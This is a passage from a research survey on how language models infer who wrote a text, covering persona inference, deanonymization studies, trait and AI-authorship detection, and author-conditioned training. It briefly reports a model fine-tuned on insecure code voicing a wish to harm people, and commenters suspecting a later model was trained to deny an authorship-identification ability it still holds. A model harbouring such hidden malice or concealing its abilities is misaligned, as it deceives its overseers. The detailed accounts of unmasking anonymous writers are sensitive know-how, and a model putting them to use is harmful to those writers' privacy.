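Further training on a narrow set of texts provides a different kind of evidence. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Others trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to give the number of U.S. states as 38. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain both results by asking what sort of character would write the training text. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century.

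A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. If the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious. The code is no longer evidence of a bad character, since a helpful person might write it on request. This result would be hard to explain if the model merely absorbed the style of the code. However, Marks and colleagues are fitting their account to known findings, and correctly predicting a new result would be stronger evidence.

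Together these experiments undermine one of Bisk and colleagues' two reasons, because training on prediction produced representations of hidden causes in networks that had no notion of them built in. They do less to undermine the other reason, that rare patterns get lost in the average, because they involve a handful of sources or characters, each with plenty of text and each quite unlike the others. Only tests on real authors can show how well models distinguish people who differ slightly.

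### Writers whom no text can tell apart

The formula that supports the inferred author also sets limits on it. Take the reviewer's sentence "This is a very insightful paper", and suppose there are two reviewers. One is always sincere. The other is a perfect ironist, who despises everything he praises but would write the same words as the sincere reviewer with the same probabilities. The odds between them, after reading any text, are

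$$\frac{P(\text{sincere} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{ironic} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{sincere})}{P(\text{ironic})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{sincere})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{ironic})}$$

The last fraction is always 1, so even a thousand pages don't change the odds. A model also couldn't learn the starting odds from these reviews, because a corpus that is 95% sincere would look the same as one that is 95% ironic. Training would never favour a model that represented two reviewers over a model that represented one, because both would have the same loss.

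Real ironists are rarely that disciplined. They exaggerate, or admit the irony in an email to a friend, which makes their text differ from that of sincere people. This limit matters more for people who try to write exactly as sincere people do, such as a flatterer who has studied what real admirers write.

Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same sequences, and they expect networks to represent the smallest one that suffices. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds that two texts leading to nearby belief states must support similar predictions about what comes next. Training therefore rewards a network for distinguishing people only to the extent that they would go on to write different things, however much their feelings differ.

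The hidden cause may also be something other than the author. When "colour" and "lorry" occur together, the writer may be British, or an American whose London publisher changed her text. A predictor can also consider too few possible authors. A Canadian might well write "colour" and "truck", but the predictor from the first example, which allows only for A and B, would assign a 65% probability to A having written something unusual. Andreas mentions both difficulties when he discusses why models fail. A model that learns a hidden variable without labels often learns the wrong one, either because several fit the text equally well or because the model's assumptions exclude the right one.

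Even a correct inference usually identifies a type of person rather than an individual. Reading "colour" removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty about whether A or B was writing, while identifying one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits. A signature or an unlikely combination of jobs and home towns can supply that much, but the model must also have read enough about that person to make use of it. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Barack Obama. But nothing in the corpus connects the forum nurse's 2019 reply with whatever she wrote after leaving nursing. The model may infer that she is an experienced nurse who is blunt and kind, a description that fits many people.

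### Many authors and no intentions

Andreas's network can write as an A-type or a B-type, but its articles don't consistently express any coherent view of the encyclopaedia's world, so he concludes that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent that intends to communicate something.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops the point with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot built on a language model can give equally sensible answers without having chosen one. If the player gives up, the chatbot might say it was thinking of a teapot. If the player then regenerates that answer, the chatbot may name a bucket instead, which fits all the earlier answers just as well.

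Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. The nurse had one aim when she sat down to type, but a base model continuing her reply starts with many possible writers, and each word it generates narrows the range. They describe the model as a simulator that can play an unlimited number of characters. They say the characters may appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own. They deliberately take no position on whether the model represents the characters internally, so the probing experiments neither support nor undermine their view.

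The game is good evidence that the chatbot had not chosen an object. It is weaker evidence that there were no intentions at all, because a person could also cheat by inventing the object at the end, and she would intend to get away with it. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could write its object down in a hidden monologue at the start of the game. The claim that the simulator has no goals rests mostly on how developers build and train base models, which leaves no obvious place for a goal other than predicting text.

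The matter is less clear for assistants. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) grants that when an agent makes plans for a user and carries them out by sending emails and buying things, there is little difference between playing an assistant and being one. It adds that if an agent had a longer lifetime and a lasting memory, it might be more legitimate to speak of its own needs and desires. Marks and colleagues think post-training mainly refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate, and they describe two extreme possibilities. The model may be like an operating system that runs the assistant without wanting anything itself, or it may have its own purposes and play the assistant to serve them. They don't claim to know how close today's assistants are to either extreme.

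## What current models can tell about the people who wrote a text

If someone pasted the forum reply about leaving nursing into an assistant and asked who wrote it, the assistant might name the nurse. If it couldn't, it might still estimate that the writer is a woman in her thirties. Its internal state might also contain information about her that doesn't affect its answer. A model can name the nurse only if it has read other writing that carries her name, but it can estimate her age from a learned link between ways of writing and ages, which may be a real pattern among writers or a stereotype.

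Most tests of whether models can name a text's writer or guess the writer's traits use post-trained assistants, so they are better evidence of what models could do in 2026 than of what text alone can teach.

### Naming a writer from unpublished text

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave three assistants 125 words from her unpublished draft of a column about a foreign television series and asked who wrote them. She reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument) that Claude Opus 4.7 named her, ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

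To rule out leaks, Piper kept the assistant's memory turned off and used a private chat. A friend then repeated the tests on his own computer, and she repeated them through the API, both with the same result.

Piper points out that the passage was plainly the start of a political column, which leaves far fewer likely authors. So she also tried a school progress report, a film review, a draft of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Opus 4.7 named her each time, although it needed about 500 words of the novel. Its explanations were often absurd. It supported its correct guess about the film review by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film, which Piper doubts.

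Opus 4.7 failed to identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. It attributed one friend's messages from a chat channel to two other members, Piper and another close friend of the writer. The model had apparently recognised the habits of their social circle and then named people in it who had written more online.

One reader of the article suggested a more mundane explanation. Piper has played this guessing game with earlier models, so Opus 4.7 might name her whenever an anonymous passage sounds roughly like her. That would explain why the model attributed her friend's messages to her, but it is a weaker explanation for other passages, which the model attributed to other mutual friends. A second reader kept getting Alexander and Yglesias as answers, then noticed that the account's saved preferences included a long list of favourite writers. After deleting the list,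 this reader repeatedly got Piper.

Other writers got less consistent results. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to name her. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens describes himself as a very minor internet presence, yet Opus 4.7 reliably named him from an account of a wrestling move, a subject he had hardly written about in public. In a follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, he reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused far more often and never named him when it did guess. Other people who repeated his experiment with Opus 4.7 had very different success rates.

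People are probably more likely to publish the result if the model names them. So these reports establish that a model can sometimes name the writer of an unpublished text, but not how often.

### Fifteen thousand unpublished reviews

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, measured how often post-trained assistants could identify who wrote a text. They gave the assistants one text at a time, without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Their largest collection was 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine learning conference that had never made the reviews or the reviewers' names public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

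Desai and colleagues also tried four kinds of text that appeared after the model's training data ended, and it did better on all of them except scientific preprints:

| Text | Share that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Stories by authors with over a million Goodreads ratings | 15 out of 15 |
| Reviews for *Nature* journals | 78% |
| Comments by Reddit users with over 500 posts in the past year | 69% (username) |
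| Scientific preprints | 46% (at least one author) |

The model could not have read these texts before, so it must have connected them with other things it had read. Results for less prolific writers support this. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate its familiarity with various authors, giving it only their names. It then correctly attributed 92% of stories by authors it rated very familiar, 20% by those it rated moderately familiar, and none of 91 stories by unknown authors.

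A model can name who wrote a new text only if its training connected the name with other writing, and that writing with a habit or interest that reappears in the new text. The nurse's reply lacks the first connection because she signed nothing, so even a model trained on everything she ever posted couldn't name her. A model trained only on the Dolma corpus, which stores comments without their authors' names, could hardly have named Reddit users. Fable 5.2's score suggests that its training text kept many usernames next to the comments, though outsiders can't inspect that text.

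These results show knowledge of a person in a limited sense. The model has information that links a particular name to particular writing, beyond what it could get by sorting people into types. But that information may not be about style. Suppose 5,000 people might have written a certain review, so identifying the reviewer takes 12.3 bits of information. If only 20 of them work on the paper's subject, and the model has information about who works on what, the subject supplies 8 bits and the reviewer's style has to supply only 4.3. If the reviewer also complains that the paper ignores three articles by the same person, that complaint may supply the remaining bits without any evidence from style.

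Desai and colleagues found similar evidence on Reddit, where Opus 5.5 failed to identify any account that was new to the forum where the comment appeared. A writer's style should carry over at least partly to a new forum, but her usual subjects may not. Another possible explanation is that these users had written less overall.

Longer reasoning helped most with slightly familiar writers. Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit users it rated a little familiar rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest, compared with a rise from 88% to 89% for users it rated very familiar. Some of the information about the less familiar users was evidently in the model but hard to retrieve, so a wrong answer after little reasoning doesn't prove that a model has no information about a writer.

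### Working out who someone is without knowing them

An assistant with web access can also name people it has never read about. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave such an assistant summaries of posts by 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed. All the users had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check the answers. The assistant named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest.

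The assistant compared facts in each summary, such as a person's career history and interests, with what it found online, so the model didn't need to have learned anything about these users in training. Writing style probably contributed little. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, and that the main change is the cost. They also warn that people who publicly link their accounts are easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

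Recognising that two texts have the same author also doesn't require knowing the author's name. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this using podcast transcripts, which preserve the speakers' words but not their voices. They gave a model about 200 words from one speaker, plus some further utterances, and asked how likely it was that the same person had said both. They measured errors at the threshold where a model wrongly accepts different-speaker pairs at the same rate as it wrongly rejects same-speaker pairs. When the samples came from different episodes, the two strongest models, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, made errors about 25% to 29% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

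Tsaprazlis and colleagues also ran a test in which both samples always came from the same episode, so that a shared subject no longer indicated a shared speaker. The error rates of the two models rose to 32% and 35%. The error rate of a conventional system that compares texts by their overall similarity rose to 46%, so that system had mostly been detecting subjects. The language models appear to have detected something about the speakers, though this may partly be their roles, since a host asks questions throughout an episode and a guest answers them.

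Both models are post-trained. Their scores fall far short of reliable identification. But a model that has never encountered a speaker can evidently detect some of what distinguishes her from the person she is talking to. A model reading two of the nurse's posts might do the same.

### Estimating the traits of strangers

Research on traits usually starts from a study by Robin Staab and colleagues, which used 520 real Reddit profiles. According to Tsaprazlis and colleagues, people annotated the profiles for eight personal attributes, and language models then inferred personal information from the text without relying on having memorized it word for word. Tsaprazlis and colleagues call the models "pretrained", which doesn't rule out post-training.

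A Reddit profile can contain years of remarks about commutes, children and exams. Someone who mentions her second year on the wards has practically stated her profession, and anyone with ordinary knowledge of nursing careers can estimate her age from it. These inferences about an individual come from what she has said and need not rely on stereotypes or writing style. But people supplied the labels by reading profiles, so a high score means that a model agrees with careful readers, who may be wrong.

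Traits are harder to detect when the text contains little information about them. Tsaprazlis and colleagues gave models pairs of transcripts from different speakers and asked whether the two speakers shared a trait. On samples from different episodes, the error rate for sex was 38% for GPT-5-mini and 42% for Llama 3.3. The models also did better than chance at judging whether both speakers had a North American accent. They must have relied on the speakers' words, since the transcripts contain no sound. For age, they were close to chance.

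The age result is hard to interpret because the labels came from programs that had estimated each speaker's age from the recording. When three people judged a sample of recordings, their majority verdict matched the programs' labels 98% of the time for sex but only 64% for age. A model could hardly do well against such unreliable labels. The results for sex and accent show a correlation between words and groups that is far too weak to justify a conclusion about any one speaker.

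### Three answers about happiness

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, deliberately looked for people who don't write as others expect. An extra-credit question on a community-college biology exam had asked students what happiness is and whether they were happy. Lee picked three handwritten answers:

- A boy of 17 wrote that happiness has many interpretations, and that he was content with life but unsure whether he was happy.
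- A woman of 28 wrote that happiness comes from within, and listed her home, her car and her phone among her reasons for being happy.
- A man of 45 wrote that happiness was having no worries, and season tickets to his ice hockey team.

Lee ran 1,081 sessions with six post-trained models. In the basic version, a model saw the three answers and had to match them to the three combinations of age and sex. Random matching would get a third of the assignments right.

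| Model | Share of answers matched correctly | Average stated confidence | Age of the 17-year-old estimated correctly without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

The last column comes from a version in which the models estimated ages without seeing options. Lee counted a single figure as correct if it was within three years of 17, and a range if it included 17. Even Claude Fable 5, which nearly always solved the matching task, usually failed to recognise a teenager without options. Lee thinks the options had helped it rule out wrong answers.

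DeepSeek V4, one of the weaker models, attributed the boy's answer to the 28-year-old woman in 25 of 42 sessions, to the 45-year-old man in 13, and to the boy in only 4. Lee concludes that such models treat formal, hedged writing as a sign of maturity, although it may only be how a teenager writes for a teacher. When Lee revealed the correct answers, DeepSeek V4's explanations mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 sessions. Because each session started afresh, it was just as confident in its next wrong answer.

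Telling the models, truthfully, that the answers came from a community-college biology exam reduced Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%. Lee suggests that the model may have treated a description of the setting as information about the kind of people in it, but did not test this. Reminding the models that writers adapt to their readers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% and had no clear effect on the three weakest models. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, sometimes on the grounds that nobody can reliably infer age or sex from an anonymous writing sample, which may be the best answer any of the models gave for texts of this length.

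The study has only three texts, and Lee chose them because they don't fit the stereotype. Suppose adults write 80% of the answers that are as formal and hedged as the boy's. A reader who attributes every such answer to an adult will be right 80% of the time, but wrong about the boy's. Lee's experiment can't show whether the models use a sensible rule like this or a baseless prejudice, because it includes no texts by typical teenagers. It does show that the models apply a rule about groups, and that they can do so with high confidence even when the rule gives the wrong answer.

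The large number of sessions doesn't make up for this. There are only six ways to match three answers to three people, and a model that picked the right one for a bad reason would repeat it in session after session. Claude Fable 5 might, for instance, have treated the task as a trick and reversed the obvious guess. Lee also didn't give the task to people, so we don't know whether a human reader would have done better than DeepSeek V4. The signed originals are lost, so nobody can check the ages. Lee is still seeking the writers' consent.

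### Moods in the internal state of a base model

An assistant's answers reflect its post-training as well as its knowledge, so some researchers examine models' internal states instead. In *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations for Psychological Human-Centered NLP*, Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) did this with several older models, including the small version of GPT-2, which is a base model.

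Soni and colleagues used 10,090 short essays by 120 American service workers, who wrote up to three times a day about how they felt and rated their own mood. The researchers ran each essay through a model, averaged the model's internal states over the tokens and fitted a linear formula to predict the ratings. They always tested the formula on writers whose essays they had not used to fit it. In a second dataset, 180 people reacted to news articles and reported how much empathy and distress they felt.

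For GPT-2, the correlations between predicted and reported values were:

| What the writers reported | Single essay | Average over a writer's essays |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant or unpleasant mood | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Energy | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Empathy | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Distress | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The formula accounts for 36% of the variation in the mood behind a single essay, a share found by squaring the correlation. GPT-2's internal state therefore contains a fair amount of information about how pleasant a writer's mood was, but almost none about how energetic she typically is. The labels describe passing states and average tendencies, and they came from the writers themselves, which is an advantage over guesses from a recording.

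The task was easy in one respect, because the service workers were writing about their feelings. If the nurse writes that she is fed up and exhausted, a list of unhappy words would predict her rating fairly well. So the experiment shows that the information is still present after the model has processed the text, but not that the model has inferred anything the writer didn't say or that the information affects which words it predicts.

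### Human or machine

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) directly compared probes with models' answers on whether a person or an AI had written a German text. This is a cruder fact about a writer than age, but he had reliable labels for it. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries. He tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and the post-trained version of each.

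Laubrock measures how well something separates the two kinds of text with a score called d′ ("d-prime"). It is zero at chance and negative if the order is the wrong way round. It can be translated into the probability of ranking a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one:

$$P(\text{correct order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Probes of the internal states had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chat messages, which means ordering 83% of such pairs correctly. On the textbook summaries they had 3.70, or more than 99%.

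The models' answers were much worse. Laubrock asked each model whether a person or an AI had written the text and compared the probabilities it gave to the two words. Many results were near chance, and some were clearly below it. The post-trained version of Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper passages, so it ordered only about 24% of the pairs correctly. A general tendency to answer "human" can't explain this, because it would shift the probabilities for all the texts without changing their order.

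Post-training made the answers less accurate on average. When Laubrock gave base and post-trained models the same prompt, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change across the six models was −0.34. A change of that size would lower a model that starts at chance from 50% of pairs correct to about 40%. Gemma 3 12B fell from 88% to 68% on the textbook summaries. But OLMo 2 improved on the chat messages, and the wording of the prompt considerably affected individual results. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the decline had usually happened by the end of instruction tuning.

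Laubrock's controls suggest that the models' internal states contained clues preserved from the surface of the text rather than hidden knowledge of who wrote it. Simple classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages. The models also had no single internal signal for AI authorship. A probe trained on newspaper passages tended to put the chat messages in the wrong order, because features that mark AI text in a newspaper can mark human text in a chat.

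The answers seemed to reflect a stereotype. On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of an AI, although the AI-written messages in that collection used more verbs. Putting 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt improved most of the results but did not close the gap between base and post-trained models. Laubrock also trained a model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. Its answers improved on newspaper passages and textbook summaries but were reversed on the chats, because it applied a correlation that was true of news but false for chats.

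Larger models have mostly overcome this failure. Desai and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 written by people. However, their documents averaged 751 words, and the 9,687 human documents were all in English, so they were easier to classify than 25 words of German chat.

### Information that is present but unused

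A probe can also detect information the experimenter gave the model. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles, half as a British academic or student and half as a Chinese one. A probe of its internal states identified the assigned nationality with 97% accuracy, although the finished texts did not differ significantly between the two groups.

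Jackson and colleagues conclude that the model encodes different styles of academic writing that don't appear in the text it produces. A simpler possibility is that the probe only found a trace of the prompt, which stated the nationality and can affect the model's internal state at every later word. No real British or Chinese author was involved, so the experiment can at most show what the model associates with the two nationalities. By Jackson and colleagues' account, these associations only partly match the differences that linguists have found between actual writers.

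*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) studies real authors and distinguishes more convincingly between whether information is present and whether it is used. It examined systems that decide whether the same team of researchers wrote two passages. The systems started from the same pretrained language model, trained on the same author-labelled papers, and differed only in how they compared passages. One averaged its internal states over a whole passage before comparing, while another compared passages token by token. When the systems searched a collection for other work by the same team, the averaging system's top 20 results included 12% of that work, and the token-by-token system's included 49%.

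Yet probes could recover features of style, such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "of" and "the", equally well from both systems. They could also recover these features from a model not trained to recognise authors. The information was available in every case, but the systems used it differently. Kulumba and colleagues replaced internal states at different depths and checked whether the ranking changed, to find out where each system relied on the information. These systems link passages to known teams and don't answer questions, so they are neither base models nor assistants.

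Opus 4.8 could no longer name Stevens. Several commenters on *Claude doesn't know who you are* suspected that the model still had the ability and that post-training had taught it to deny this. One writer reported that Opus 4.8 recognised an extract from their forthcoming post but didn't include them in its first twenty guesses for another piece, which Opus 4.7 had attributed correctly. Another commenter pointed out that Opus 4.8 also did worse on some tests unrelated to authorship, so it might simply be weaker in some respects.

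Laubrock's results make the suspicion more plausible, since they show that post-training can change a model's answers about a text while the relevant information remains in its internal state. But telling people from machines falls far short of identifying Stevens, and outsiders can't probe Opus 4.8. One commenter proposed a test that doesn't need access to that model, comparing how often an open base model and its post-trained version name the right author.

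## Training that adds information about authors, audiences or situations

The filters that produced the Dolma corpus separated the nurse's reply from her name, from the thread and from everything else she wrote. Developers can put some of this back, which allows a test of the claim that plain text leaves people out. If a text already carried everything relevant about its author, supplying information about her separately would hardly improve a model's predictions. For an ideal predictor, the improvement at the next token is

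$$I(w_{t+1}; H \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Here H is the human context, and the quantity is the number of bits H adds about the next token once the earlier tokens are known. With real models, a gain can mean that the text lacked some information or that the model had failed to extract it. If there is no gain, the information may have been redundant, or the model may never have learned to use it.

### One universal author

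In *Large Human Language Models*, Soni and colleagues propose that a model should predict each word from the earlier words and the human context together:

$$P(X \mid H) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, H)$$

Ordinary training leaves out H. Soni and colleagues argue that it therefore treats documents by many people as the work of "a single universal author", and they call this an ecological fallacy. The term usually refers to drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, but they use it for treating observations from one source as independent. A pollster would make this mistake by interviewing ten people a hundred times each and treating the answers as if they came from a thousand people.

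A base model can adjust to the apparent author as it reads a document, but it starts afresh with each new document. Suppose writer A, who favours "colour" and "lorry", has already published a document containing "colour". Given this document and the fact that the same author wrote the next one, a predictor could give "lorry" a probability of 0.725 before reading any of the next one. A model trained in the ordinary way would give it 0.425.

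### A vector that follows the writer

Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, built a model called HaRT that links a person's posts in this way. They started from the small version of GPT-2 and used posts by about 100,000 Facebook and Twitter users, each with at least 50 posts and 1,000 words. HaRT reads one person's posts in the order she wrote them, in blocks of 1,024 tokens, and maintains a list of numbers called a user vector:

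1. The vector starts as an average computed from the posts of more than 500 users.
2. After each block, HaRT combines the old vector with its internal state for that block to produce a new one.
3. During the next block, the vector influences how much weight the network gives to each of the earlier words.

HaRT isn't given the user's age, sex or name, so H consists entirely of the user's other writing. Because the vector changes from block to block, it could in principle reflect passing moods as well as lasting traits.

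Soni and colleagues measured the benefit with perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A model with a perplexity of 48 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely tokens. On posts by 2,000 new users, HaRT had a perplexity of 26.1, compared with 48.5 for a version of GPT-2 that had trained on the same training posts as HaRT, but one at a time. The difference is 0.89 bits per token. *Large Human Language Models* describes the improvement as up to 20 points of perplexity.

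This comparison favours HaRT, because GPT-2 processed each post by itself. HaRT could use anything in the author's earlier posts, including details that reveal little about the author. For example, someone who posted about a football match an hour ago will probably mention the same team again. To separate the effect of information about the author from the effect of extra text, we would need to compare HaRT with a model given equally many posts by other people on the same subjects.

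HaRT was also better than GPT-2 at judging whether a tweet's author was for or against something, such as legal abortion. It scored 71.1 to GPT-2's 68.6 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. HaRT still scored 70.8 when the researchers withheld the author's earlier tweets, so most of its advantage on this task came from something it had learned in training, and very little came from information about the author.

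### Groups and individuals

In *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (2024), Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues asked whether it also helps to treat people as members of groups. They trained versions of HaRT to predict the next word along with either the user's age or their score for openness, a personality trait.

| Context used in training | Age (correlation) | Openness (correlation) | Stance (F1) | Perplexity |
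|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2) | 0.839 | 0.521 | 68.6 | 36.4 |
| Individual (HaRT) | 0.868 | 0.619 | 71.1 | 28.2 |
| Individual and age | 0.890 | 0.658 | 70.8 | 31.8 |
| Individual and openness | 0.884 | 0.643 | 70.1 | 30.3 |

Combining individual and group information gave the best estimates of age and openness. The version that had first learned to predict age estimated openness best. The high correlations for age mostly reflect large differences, such as those between teenagers and middle-aged people. Among users over 45, the correlation between the best model's estimates and true age was only about 0.2.

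Individual context alone did best on stance, but the 2024 paper found no significant difference between HaRT and GPT-2 on this task. The 2022 paper, which used a different significance test, had reported a significant difference between the same two scores.

Perplexity is the measure most relevant to the critics' claim, and adding the group labels worsened it. HaRT's lead over GPT-2 is also much smaller here, at about 8 points or 0.37 bits per token. The size of the benefit evidently depends a lot on the test.

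### The same idea in a larger model

HaRT is small, with about 124 million parameters, and a larger model might already infer from a single document what HaRT gets from the author's history. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries using author history with Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters.

Simply adding an author's earlier writing to Llama's input made a classifier trained on the model's internal states worse at all six tasks that involved judging individual documents, but better at estimating the author's age and occupation. Four of the six document tasks involved predicting a reviewer's star rating. When the researchers included the earlier writing in a prompt to the post-trained version of Llama, it improved on three of the document tasks and got worse on the other three.

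The history was more useful when the researchers also adjusted Llama itself for each task. This improved the results for all four kinds of review and for age. The F1 score for business reviews, for example, rose from 70.9 to 74.4. Results for occupation improved in two of three runs with different random starting points. In the third, they improved only after the researchers had first trained Llama to predict words in 889 million tokens of text grouped by author. Results for stance and sentiment did not reliably improve, but the typical author in those datasets has only one tweet, so there was little history to use.

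A reviewer's history can also mislead a model. One reviewer, whose earlier reviews were mostly long complaints, praised a Chinese meal and gave it four stars. Llama predicted four stars from the review alone, but one star when it also had the reviewer's history.

As a control, Soni and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on the same text with each document kept separate. When both copies were given the author's history, the one trained on grouped documents did better on all eight tasks. This suggests that a model can learn to use an author's other writing. But they trained the control copy on pieces of at most 200 tokens and the other on sequences of up to 8,192, so the difference may partly come from training on longer inputs. They could also train only about 0.17% of Llama's parameters, so we can't tell from this experiment what training a large model from scratch on grouped text would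 do.

Researchers still use HaRT for psychological work. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026) uses it to predict well-being. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* found that, on the service workers' essays about their moods, representations using HaRT's user vector did best when averaged over a person's writing.

### Where and when someone is writing

An author's earlier posts are still text, but *LMSOC* (Kulkarni, Mishra and Haghighi, 2021) gave BERT facts that the writer might never have typed. It represented the year or place of a sentence as a list of numbers, with similar lists for neighbouring years or cities, and added that list to BERT's input as one extra item. The researchers trained the model on 10 million tweets from ten American cities, using the users' locations, and then tested it on the 50 largest cities.

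Kulkarni and colleagues had the models fill in the blank in "I reside in the state of ____" and scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first in a model's list of guesses and one half if it always comes second. Ordinary BERT scored 0.28 and LMSOC 0.78. For a sentence about driving to another city for work, the median distance from the speaker to the model's top guess was 957 km with BERT and 178 km with LMSOC. For a speaker in Pittsburgh, LMSOC ranked Columbus, Ohio, above Philadelphia, which is in the same state as Pittsburgh but farther away.

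LMSOC is given the missing fact when it makes its prediction, whereas the image-trained models in the subtitle test were given only the words. The result shows that facts outside a text can help a great deal when the text doesn't include them. But the test sentences contain almost no clues to the answer. A location label would add much less to a tweet about fog over the Golden Gate Bridge.

### A friendship stated in a prompt

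The relationship between writer and reader also affects what people write. *Examining the Role of Relationship Alignment in Large Language Models* (Altenburger, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 665,000 public comments on Facebook posts. Including the age and gender of the writer and reader, and how close their friendship was, improved statistical predictions of all eight tones studied, among them humour, worry and gratitude.

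The researchers then had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 write comments on 10,000 posts, sometimes stating the relationship in the prompt. When a human comment was 1% stronger in some tone, the model's comment was on average 0.43% stronger without the relationship in the prompt and 0.41% stronger with it. Stating the relationship made the model's comments match the human ones more closely in insults and surprise, but less closely in four other tones, including emotional support and worry.

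Altenburger and colleagues also compared how the tone of human and model comments depended on the relationship. Stating the relationship significantly changed 21 of the 64 associations they examined, and 17 of those moved away from the human pattern. Mentioning friendship had the largest effect. They suggest that the model gives stated relationships too much weight because its training data doesn't label them. The analysis of human comments had shown that the relationship does carry information, so the model's failure to benefit from it doesn't mean that the post already contained that information.

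The labels were also crude. When one person announced that he had bought a new home, a human commenter asked whether to bring golf clubs, apparently alluding to their history of playing golf together. Llama congratulated the poster and called him "buddy". The labels for this pair gave only their ages, their genders and the word "friends", so nobody could have inferred the golf history from them. Richer descriptions, or training on conversations labelled with the speakers' relationships, might work better, but this study tested only prompts.

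### Web addresses as labels

Larger pretraining experiments have mostly used a label that is easier to obtain, the document's web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put a site name such as "en.wikipedia.org" before each document for the first 90% of training and removed the names for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on a set of question-answering tests as a model trained without site names on 240 billion.

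Three details count against reading this result as evidence that plain text lacks something important. First, random strings worked as well as real site names, provided each site always had the same string. The model therefore benefited from learning which documents belonged together, which fits Soni and colleagues' complaint about treating related documents as independent. Second, short topic labels such as "technology leader biography" worked almost as well. Another language model had produced these labels from the documents themselves, so they added no information from outside the text. Third, the final model's perplexity on ordinary text was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the model trained without site names, so it had not become better at predicting words when site names were absent.

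Site names could still affect the model's answers after training. In one test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The two prompts differed only in their apparent source, as with the prompt about Professor Smith.

Follow-up studies have produced mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) did not reproduce the benefit of removing the addresses at the end of training. It found a benefit from mixing labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that detailed labels for quality or topic also speed up training, while coarse ones do not, and that combining two useful labels brings no lasting advantage.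 It also notes that the end of a full address often summarises the page, so it can reveal some of the words that follow.

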